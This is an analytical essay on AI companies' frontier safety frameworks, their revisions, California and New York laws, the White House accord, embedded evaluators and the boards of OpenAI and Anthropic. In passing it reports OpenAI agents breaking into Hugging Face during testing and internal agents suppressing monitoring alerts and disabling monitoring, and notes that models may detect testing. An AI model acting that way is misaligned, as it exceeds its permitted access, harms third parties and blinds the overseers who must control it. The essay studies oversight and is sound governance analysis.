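Most leading AI developers set out their safety criteria in a frontier safety framework. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had done so. Six others that made the promise, including the French developer Mistral, had not. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek never made the promise.

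### From a risk to a decision

A framework works as a set of conditional promises. The company names a risk, for example that criminals will use its model to attack computer networks. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would be too dangerous without extra protection, and describes how it will test whether a model has reached it. If a model has, the company promises to add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or tighter security against theft of the model. The framework also names the people who decide whether the safeguards are good enough for the company to continue.

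Stelling and colleagues describe the ideal version as two linked thresholds, one for the danger and one for the protection. As a hypothetical example, a company might promise that if a model completes half of a set of simulated network attacks, its filters must stop 99.9 per cent of requests for help with such attacks. If the filters fall short, the company pauses. The company should derive both figures from its risk tolerance, the probability and severity of harm it is prepared to accept.

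Developers are much better at describing who decides than at stating how much risk they accept. Ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50 per cent for their procedures for approving or stopping a model, but all twelve scored below 25 per cent for defining a risk tolerance. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also found no clear method for defining acceptable risk or for linking a model's capabilities to it. A safety performance standard needs both a criterion and a level that counts as good enough, and most frameworks define the level poorly.

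### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical threshold

OpenAI's handling of its GPT-6 Astra model in 2026 shows how the parts work together. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2025, has two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is at Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI promised safeguards before releasing a model at High, and for a model at Critical it also promised safeguards during development and a halt to further development until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate.

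On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was at the Critical level, and it paused any internal work on Astra where that work did not meet strengthened controls, Reuters reported at the time. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. It restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and began releasing a more restricted version two days later.

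Under the framework, a committee of OpenAI staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and proposed safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership makes the decision and can do so without the group's involvement. A board committee can reverse the decision.

The episode is evidence that a developer will apply a threshold even when doing so is inconvenient. OpenAI gave its most important new product its most alarming label, delayed work on it and withheld some of its capabilities. But the Hugging Face attack had happened only weeks earlier, so OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. OpenAI also defined the threshold, chose the safeguards, judged them sufficient and approved the release 27 days after first saying it could not rule out Critical. Version 2 left the safeguards for Critical to be specified later, so an outsider reading it in 2025 could not have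 worked out what OpenAI would have to do before releasing such a model.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Developers that write their own safety criteria can also change them. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies more on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which describe planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of Anthropic's models.

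Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one careful developer might make the world less safe. If its competitors carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. This argument has some force, because a company that stops alone gives up revenue and influence, and another developer may build the dangerous model a few months later anyway.

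The main objection is that safety standards could weaken across the industry if every developer reasons this way. Stelling and colleagues, who graded the previous version of Anthropic's policy, gave this warning and found that several developers already measured risk relative to their competitors. Suppose three developers are within two months of one another and each promises to pause only if it has a large lead. None of them will pause, even if all three would prefer that everyone did. A promise to pause if the others also pause would avoid this problem, but it would require an agreement between companies and a way to check that they had stopped, which no company can provide in a policy about its own conduct.

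The old pledge was also valuable to outsiders because it was simple. They could ask whether Anthropic had the safeguards it had promised and, if it didn't, whether it had stopped. To apply the new condition, they would need to know how far ahead Anthropic was and what lead counts as significant, and Anthropic is best placed to answer both questions.

### Revisions that companies do not fully explain

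The end of the pledge was widely reported, but many smaller changes in the same revision were harder to notice. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could find of the twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. He called a change material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, how strongly it bound the company or what would follow from a test result. He then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

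The companies published accounts of eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. They clearly identified 36 per cent of these changes. For another 34 per cent, they mentioned only the general kind of commitment affected, for instance by announcing that safeguards had become less prescriptive without listing which ones. They did not mention the remaining 30 per cent. Elon Musk's company xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

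| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | New | Not clearly identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |

Across all twelve revisions, 75 per cent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The share falls to a little under half if the 173 new commitments are included. Companies failed to clearly identify 70 per cent of weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings.

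One of Zhu's examples is from Google DeepMind, which had set a threshold for models that speed up AI research "substantially", such as by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. A later version omits the doubling and the dates, although the company said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit for most revisions of its policy, but it did not do so for version 3.0. In its account of the changes, it explained at length why it was loosening its commitments but did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

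A weakness of the study is that Claude models, made by one of the companies it examines, did much of the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The models' codes often differed from his on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. They matched his much more often on whether the company had mentioned the change at all, and in a sample of fifty commitments the models also coded most changes as weakenings. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the overall pattern. Zhu does not claim that the companies meant to hide anything, since the staff who write a summary may describe only the changes they were thinking about.

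### How good the promises are, and whether companies keep them

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the French non-profit SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33. Google DeepMind scored 20, xAI 16 and the Canadian developer Cohere 8. The median was 18.

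These scores are low partly because the benchmark was deliberately ambitious. AI developers have had only a few years to develop their methods, whereas nuclear engineers had decades. A fairer comparison is with what other AI companies already do. A framework that combined the best existing answer on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so most developers could improve a lot by copying one another. The gap was widest in how companies organise their decisions, which requires no new science. Seven frameworks had no provision for internal audit of AI risks.

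The grades apply only to the documents, so a company that writes little down will score badly even if it is careful in practice. A company may also score well for detailed promises that it breaks. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's testing, despite committing to share evaluation results.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked at conduct more directly. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight promises to the Biden administration, including to test models for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft. The paper divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and used public evidence up to the end of 2024 to assess whether each company had met them. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 and Apple met four. The average was 53 per cent.

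Companies scored highest, at 92 per cent, on promises to help people recognise AI-generated images and audio, but many met these only because they made no models of that kind. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Eleven scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the researchers' test for having arrangements to share information on risks with the government. Some of the zeros may be unfair, because a company can protect its weights well and have good reasons not to describe how. But the White House had set up no way to monitor the promises, so outsiders could not tell whether a company that disclosed nothing had done anything.

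### State laws that enforce a company's own document

California has turned some of these promises into legal duties. Under its SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer's published framework must explain how the company has incorporated national standards, international standards and industry best practice. The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties (California Governor's Office, 2025, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*). A company can face these penalties for breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear.

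The state does not set the thresholds or specify which safeguards a model needs. The attorney general can therefore enforce a promise to stop 99.9 per cent of dangerous requests much more easily than a promise of "appropriate" filters, so the law could encourage vaguer frameworks. Developers can also change their criteria, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within thirty days of a material change. Zhu found that companies failed to clearly identify 60 per cent of changes in revisions completed before the law took effect and 67 per cent afterwards. With only three revisions before and five after, this cannot show that the law made things worse, but there is no sign yet that it has helped.

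New York's RAISE Act, like California's law, leaves large developers to write their own safety protocols. From January 2027, they will have to publish these protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Union's code of practice also requires signatories to maintain a framework, but specifies in more detail what it must contain.

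CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state's suit against OpenAI over the attack relies on older laws, including its general Unfair Competition Law. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation. That is far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million, but the public nuisance claim does not depend on what OpenAI had written in its framework.

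### The White House accord

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Each company made four commitments:

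1. To monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and ensure that they do not break into computer systems.
2. To give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. To have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls as well.
4. To have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and receive reports from both the internal and external assessors.

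Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the signatories announced no means of enforcing it. Londono (2026), at the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but noted that it left other questions open.

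Under the accord, an auditor will assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", according to the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The company decides what the controls are intended to do. If it designs its monitoring to review 1 per cent of what its agents do, and the system reliably reviews 1 per cent, an auditor could truthfully report that the control works. The accord does not require the auditor to judge whether 1 per cent is enough.

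The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor and no single method of testing. The industry plans to create an authority that may eventually set a shared standard, but for now each company can write its own.

According to the broadcaster CNA, the companies agreed with officials on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim for the board committee to review compliance by the same day. A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it settles the minimum standards for the controls the auditor will examine. This order makes sense if the auditor helps find gaps in the draft standards, but it also lets the company choose an auditor and then write standards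 it knows it will pass.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess developers, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore fulfil the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them, but the gap she describes is real. A government could close it by approving auditors or requiring audits of a set depth.

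A second voluntary agreement followed in November. Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands signed the Paris call for AI safety and security with ten developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, according to BetaKit. The companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warning of dangers and shut down systems that go wrong. They also agreed to develop and follow common technical standards, which goes further than each company following its own. But the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed, and it is unclear how anyone will enforce the promises.

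### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. According to the news agency ANI, in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to using them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In November, in the same week that California sued it, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that study AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each organisation will do.

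| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring, in two assessments centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | What is missing from OpenAI's own tests of alignment after the main training |
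| Goodfire | Models during training, to help find and fix faults |

The assessors can, as needed, see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible. Apollo will also see records of behaviour that OpenAI flagged and of how it intervened. This is far more than a customer or a regulator normally gets. The access matters partly because finished models may notice that someone is testing them. In addition, the Associated Press reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, so an assessor who saw only the company's summary of its alerts could miss the behaviour they were supposed to catch.

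How freely the assessors can criticise OpenAI is less clear. OpenAI said public reporting was one purpose of the scheme, and Goodfire will publish its findings, although its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. ITPro's report does not mention whether OpenAI can delay or edit publications, or whether it pays the assessors. Both affect how far readers can trust a favourable result, because an assessor that depends on OpenAI for money or future access has a reason to soften its findings.

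ITPro also doesn't mention any fixed consequence for a serious finding. Under the accord, the finding would go to the board committee, which is supposed to ensure that the company fixes the problem. An assessor could embarrass OpenAI by publishing the finding, and that might lead a court or regulator to step in, but the accord gives the assessor no power to stop a training run or a release. In Grant and Keohane's terms, the assessor can judge OpenAI against a standard, but its only sanction is damage to the company's reputation.

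### The case for and against

The best argument for letting developers write the criteria is that they know the most about their models. They see them months before anyone else and can watch how abilities develop during training. Trump made a version of this argument after signing the accord, telling reporters that the models were very complex and that it was hard for an outsider to "get into" them. Developers can also move quickly. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and confirmed one as Critical in September, and few legislatures could have written and revised a technical threshold in those seven months. When one company adopts a demanding practice, its competitors also can't claim as easily that it is impossible.

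However, outsiders can acquire some of this knowledge if a developer chooses to let them examine its models closely, as OpenAI did with the four assessors. A company may also fail to act on what its own staff know. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack and that the company ignored them.

Setting a safety criterion takes more than technical expertise. An engineer can estimate how likely a model is to help someone attack a power station, and how much a filter would reduce that probability. Deciding what remaining probability is acceptable requires a value judgement about other people's safety, which the engineer has no special authority to make. The developer gains most from a lenient limit, while people who live near the power station would bear much of the harm from an attack. Under current frameworks,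 the developer makes both the estimate and the value judgement, and often does not state the value judgement.

Developers could design the tests while someone else sets the level that a model must meet. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six arrangements for governing AI and judged voluntary commitments to have the weakest institutional design, although they are the mechanism in operation for the most capable models. The ratings are a single analyst's, but the frameworks themselves support the same concern, since they give the company's own leadership the final say on almost every decision. Inside the company, only the board can overrule those leaders, and few frameworks give it a clear role in doing so. Nine of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded scored 10 per cent or less for oversight by a board risk committee.

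## Boards with a public mission at OpenAI and Anthropic

The directors of an ordinary company can overrule its chief executive, but they answer to the shareholders who elect them. OpenAI and Anthropic each changed this so that someone on or above the board would have a duty to the public. In principle, this gives some protection to people who own no shares and have no vote in the United States. But these people have no say themselves and would depend on a few directors or trustees, whom they did not choose, to act for them.

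### OpenAI's charity and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, and its 2018 charter stated that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest. Large models cost more to train than donors would pay, so in 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could raise money from investors and pay them a capped return. The charity's board controlled the subsidiary. Microsoft became by far the largest investor but had no seat on the board.

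On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. They did not legally need anyone else's consent. Three days later Microsoft announced it would hire Altman, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him unless the board resigned. Investors also pressed for his return. Many employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal at risk.

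Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. Staff, investors and Microsoft prevailed because OpenAI could not operate without the labour, money and computing power they supplied, much as the power view of organisations would predict. Many of the staff may have been motivated by a belief that OpenAI would do more good under Altman, as well as by money. People exposed to the risks of AI had no comparable way to put pressure on either side.

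In their letter, employees complained that the directors had said allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That could be true for a charity with a duty to humanity if its business had become dangerous enough, but the board had published no criterion for deciding when it had. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for the new board, attributed it to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The episode is therefore good evidence that a board with full legal authority may be unable to remove a popular chief executive, but weaker evidence about whether the same board could have stopped a dangerous model.

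The old board also had trouble getting information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. When Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI went to trial, former directors testified that Altman had misled them, according to Fortune (2026). The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026.

### The 2025 restructuring and its conditions

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the charity would no longer control the business. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, had the authority to object because they oversee charitable assets. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the charity would stay in control.

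The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance investors' interests with those of the people it affects and with a public mission stated in its charter. The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The main conditions on which the attorneys general let the plan go ahead were:

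- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the foundation. It can require safeguards, or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, and can observe the company's board meetings.
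- Within a year, the foundation must have at least two directors, including that chair, who do not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI gives the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

The second condition is unusually strict, because ordinary public benefit corporations, including Anthropic, only have to balance their mission against other interests. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* confirms that OpenAI wrote the condition into its certificate of incorporation. If OpenAI's directors delayed a model for safety reasons and lost billions of dollars in sales, shareholders could not easily argue that the directors should have given the money more weight.

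The foundation's independence is much weaker. At first, all its directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chaired the safety committee. If the foundation considered removing the company's directors for neglecting the mission, most of the voters would be judging themselves. Two directors who sit only on the foundation's board can ask the others awkward questions but can't outvote them.

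The committee's power to halt a release also comes late in a model's development, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. The committee's power to require safeguards may extend to tests, but the conditions are less clear about whether it can halt training or internal use than about whether it can halt a release.

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, thinks the restructuring left the underlying problem unsolved, Fortune reports. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) compares the AI companies with Ben & Jerry's, which kept an independent board to protect its social mission after Unilever bought it in 2000. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, who kept selling there, and the independent board sued. Unilever could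 sell the business to which the mission applied even though the board had authority over the mission.

### OpenAI's safety committee in 2026

The committee had several occasions to use its powers in 2026, including the Hugging Face attack and the release of Astra, which OpenAI had rated Critical for cybersecurity. It is unclear whether the committee ever used them. When OpenAI abandoned the planned release of Astra's successor in September, CNA attributed the decision simply to the company. The committee may have insisted on it in private, or managers may have acted first because they knew the committee could overrule them. The committee may also have played no part. Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened.

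In October, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, publicly appealed to the committee and two other groups because these held "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". They wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that conduct OpenAI had recently treated as normal now seemed to be grounds for dismissal, and that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

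The public evidence does not settle who was right. The dispute matters for the committee either way, because part-time directors depend on employees to tell them what is going wrong. If employees think they could lose their jobs for raising a concern, the committee may not learn of a problem in time to act, whatever its formal powers.

OpenAI's staff still have considerable influence. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes one case, drawing on internal Slack messages. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Staff pressure helped defeat the board in 2023, but on safety it might now support the board. Employees also have their own interests, including the value of their shares, so the public can't rely on them to take its side.

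### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In 2023, Anthropic created a separate trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to protect its mission. The trust is meant to have five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements that insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. Anthropic picked the first trustees after a long search, and the trustees have since elected their own successors for one-year terms.

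Neil "Buddy" Shah, who made his career in global health, chairs the trust. Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank, joined in 2025. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined in January 2026. At the time, Anthropic described the trust's role as selecting directors and advising the company's leaders. Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on AI alignment, was one of the original trustees but left in 2024. To thezvi, the trust now looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

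The trustees hold Class T shares, which carry no right to profits but let them elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. They have no direct control over the company's models. In the original design, the trust would elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The trust's early appointees to the board included two technology executives, Jay Kreps of Confluent and Reed Hastings of Netflix.

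Stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent by a large enough majority, which would rise as the trust gained seats. Until November 2025, one route required 75 per cent of a defined part of the voting power, and another involved majorities of founders' and preferred stock, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026). Such an escape clause is defensible because trustees can make mistakes and nobody had tried this design before. However, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

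### The trust after the listing

Anthropic's prospectus answered some of these questions. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) credits the trust with electing four of the seven directors, a majority. But the fourth seat comes with a restriction, which Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes:

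| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust alone |
| Three | Other shareholders, among whom the seven co-founders hold a majority of the votes |
| One | The trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must consent to any appointment or removal |

Anthropic expects its founders to control the nominating committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, using an exemption from the usual Nasdaq rule that the committee be independent. The exemption is available because the trust elects a majority of the board. The trust's formal majority therefore helped the founders get a say over the director who completes that majority.

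If the trustees wanted to remove the chief executive, Dario Amodei, they could not dismiss him directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They could replace their own three directors with people who agreed with them, but they would still need a fourth vote on the seven-member board. If the seventh director supported Amodei, the trust could remove that director only with the consent of a committee that Amodei's co-founders are likely to control. If the three directors elected by other shareholders also backed him, he would keep his job by four votes to three.

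Anthropic's seven co-founders vote as a bloc on general shareholder matters. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that a majority of the seven decides how to cast their 50.1 per cent of the votes, so four people can outvote every other shareholder. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders get special votes on whether to do so, mostly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

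Once most of the founders have gone, their special share will disappear and the trust will have much more control. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which will make a hostile takeover harder. For now, the public depends at least as much on the founders' commitment to safety as on the trust. The founders have given some grounds for confidence, including a promise to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, but they also run the business that the trust is supposed to check.

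The structure protects Anthropic from its shareholders' votes but not from every financial pressure. An opinion article at Common Dreams argued that once pension and index funds own the shares, a "vast investor constituency" will fight any proposal to slow development. Employees who own stock would also lose money if the company paused, and the founders need to keep those employees.

### Whether directors serve the groups they promise to serve

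In 2019 the chief executives of more than 180 large American companies signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, a lobbying group, promising to deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. For *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked the companies whether their boards had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that replied, only one said yes. Bebchuk and Tallarita inferred that the chief executives had not expected the statement to change much, since they would normally take a major policy change to the board.

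They also drew on a study of more than 100 private equity takeovers in states whose laws let directors consider groups other than shareholders when selling a company. The directors bargained for higher prices for shareholders and often for benefits for executives, but they rarely obtained any protection for employees who might lose their jobs under the new owner. The study is better evidence than the statement because these directors were legally free to help employees and had an obvious opportunity to do so.

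Bebchuk and Tallarita argue that directors have little to gain by helping other groups at shareholders' expense, because shareholders elect them and their pay often depends on the share price. They also warn that promises to serve other groups make executives less accountable and weaken the case for laws that would protect those groups.

Defenders of stakeholder governance replied that the evidence came from companies that had changed little. The management scholar Colin Mayer argued that a company can build its purpose into its charter, ownership and governance, so the behaviour of ordinary firms does not show what such a company would do. William Savitt and Aneil Kovvali defended directors' ability to weigh competing interests and doubted that focusing strictly on shareholders served other groups better.

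Mayer's reply applies well to the two AI developers, which have changed who chooses directors and, in OpenAI's case, what directors may consider. Anthropic's trustees gain nothing when the share price rises, which removes a reason to favour shareholders but doesn't give them a reason to favour the public. No group exposed to the harm can dismiss a trustee or cut an OpenAI director's pay. CNA notes that only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its mission, and they need 2 per cent of the stock or $2 million worth. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million would buy about 24,000 shares.

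### Publishing who can say no

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as a person's ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse course, with something to lose by failing to do so. As a first step, it proposes that developers publish a governance map showing who can stop a large training run, a release or the use of AI agents outside a sealed environment, who can override that person, and who must be told about the override. A developer could publish one next week without waiting for its competitors.

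The public facts are enough for a rough map of the two boards:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a release over management's objection | The foundation's safety committee, or the company's board | A majority of the board |
| What directors weigh on safety | The mission only | Investors, people affected and the mission |
| Who can change the directors | The foundation | The trust for three seats, the founders in effect for three, both for the seventh |
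| Use of the power to halt in 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |

Rosenbacke and colleagues would not accept this map as an answer, because it names bodies rather than people. They also ask for a date, a number that someone else can check, and a stop that someone has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has. They do not want readers to treat the number of stops as a score, since frequent stops can mean either vigilant supervision or poor control earlier on. They think the number of decisions changed after a challenge is more informative.

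That number would come from a decision register. For each important decision, the developer would record who supplied the evidence, who objected and why, who decided, whether anyone could still reverse the decision, and what happened afterwards. A public summary would name anyone who overrode a warning but keep objectors' names confidential, so that junior staff could object safely. Each AI agent would also have a named owner, a stated purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date. Such a register would show whether OpenAI's safety committee influenced the decision to abandon Astra's successor.

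The second measure is to place a supervisor inside each developer, with independent funding and the power to stop certain actions. The embedded evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised get access but not that power. A contract could provide it, but a developer facing an expensive stop might withdraw, so according to the paper a law will probably be necessary eventually. Even legal powers are not always enough. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad authority over it, but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

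The third measure records how long a model takes to build and how long independent reviewers need to check it. Suppose a developer finishes a model every four months, and a single team needs six months to review each one. The first review ends six months after its model is ready, the second ends eight months after, and the delay keeps growing by two months with each model. The developer would also state in advance which checks it must complete before taking the next step.

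Nobody has tested these proposals together on an AI developer. Rosenbacke and colleagues support them with fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to quarantine, but they chose the examples themselves, and a list of familiar institutions will tend to leave out ideas that disappeared because they failed. Three of the four also disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. The governance map is still worth making, since it would take little effort and would expose gaps such as Anthropic's seventh seat.

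### When to use the power to stop

OpenAI's restructuring gave a committee clear authority to halt a release, and Anthropic's trust can influence who sits on the board that has this authority. Neither arrangement specifies how dangerous a model must be before its release should be halted, and "the long-term benefit of humanity" is too broad to settle the question. Two directors who agree that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster could vote differently and both sincerely claim to be serving the mission. One might vote to halt the release because the risk is too high, and the other to allow it because a less careful competitor will otherwise take the lead.

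OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission helps by excluding one bad reason for releasing a model, but it leaves the acceptable level of risk to their judgement. The committee can also halt a model that passes OpenAI's thresholds, which is useful if the thresholds are too lax. It then has to decide case by case what is safe enough, and outsiders have no stated level for judging its decision.

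Anthropic's experience suggests that a board with a public mission will not necessarily defend a strict safety standard. Under the company's safety policy before February 2026, changes needed the board's approval, in consultation with the trust. If Anthropic followed that procedure, the bodies responsible for protecting its mission took part in the decision to drop its pledge to pause. They may have found the company's reasons convincing, but the change left them with a less definite standard to enforce.

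A public benefit corporation must also set standards for its mission and report on its progress at least every two years, but the law does not require an independent audit. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports experts' view that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which ends with a commentary by the trust, sets out the company's own definition of success under five headings, the first of which is "The technical problems of AI safety are solved". That first goal is worthy, but it doesn't help a director decide whether to release a model before those problems are solved.

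In banking, the Basel Committee, which brings together central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, develops common standards. National supervisors enforce them and can discipline banks. The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the supervisors' power, but no equivalent of the Basel standards to apply.

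## A standards body run by the industry

A common standard like Basel's would remove one of the developers' main excuses. If every frontier developer had to meet the same criteria, none would lose business by being the only careful one. A company could also promise to pause if its competitors did, because someone would be checking those competitors. Several developers favour a self-regulatory organisation, which an industry funds to write and enforce rules for its members, sometimes under a government agency.

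### Hassabis's proposal

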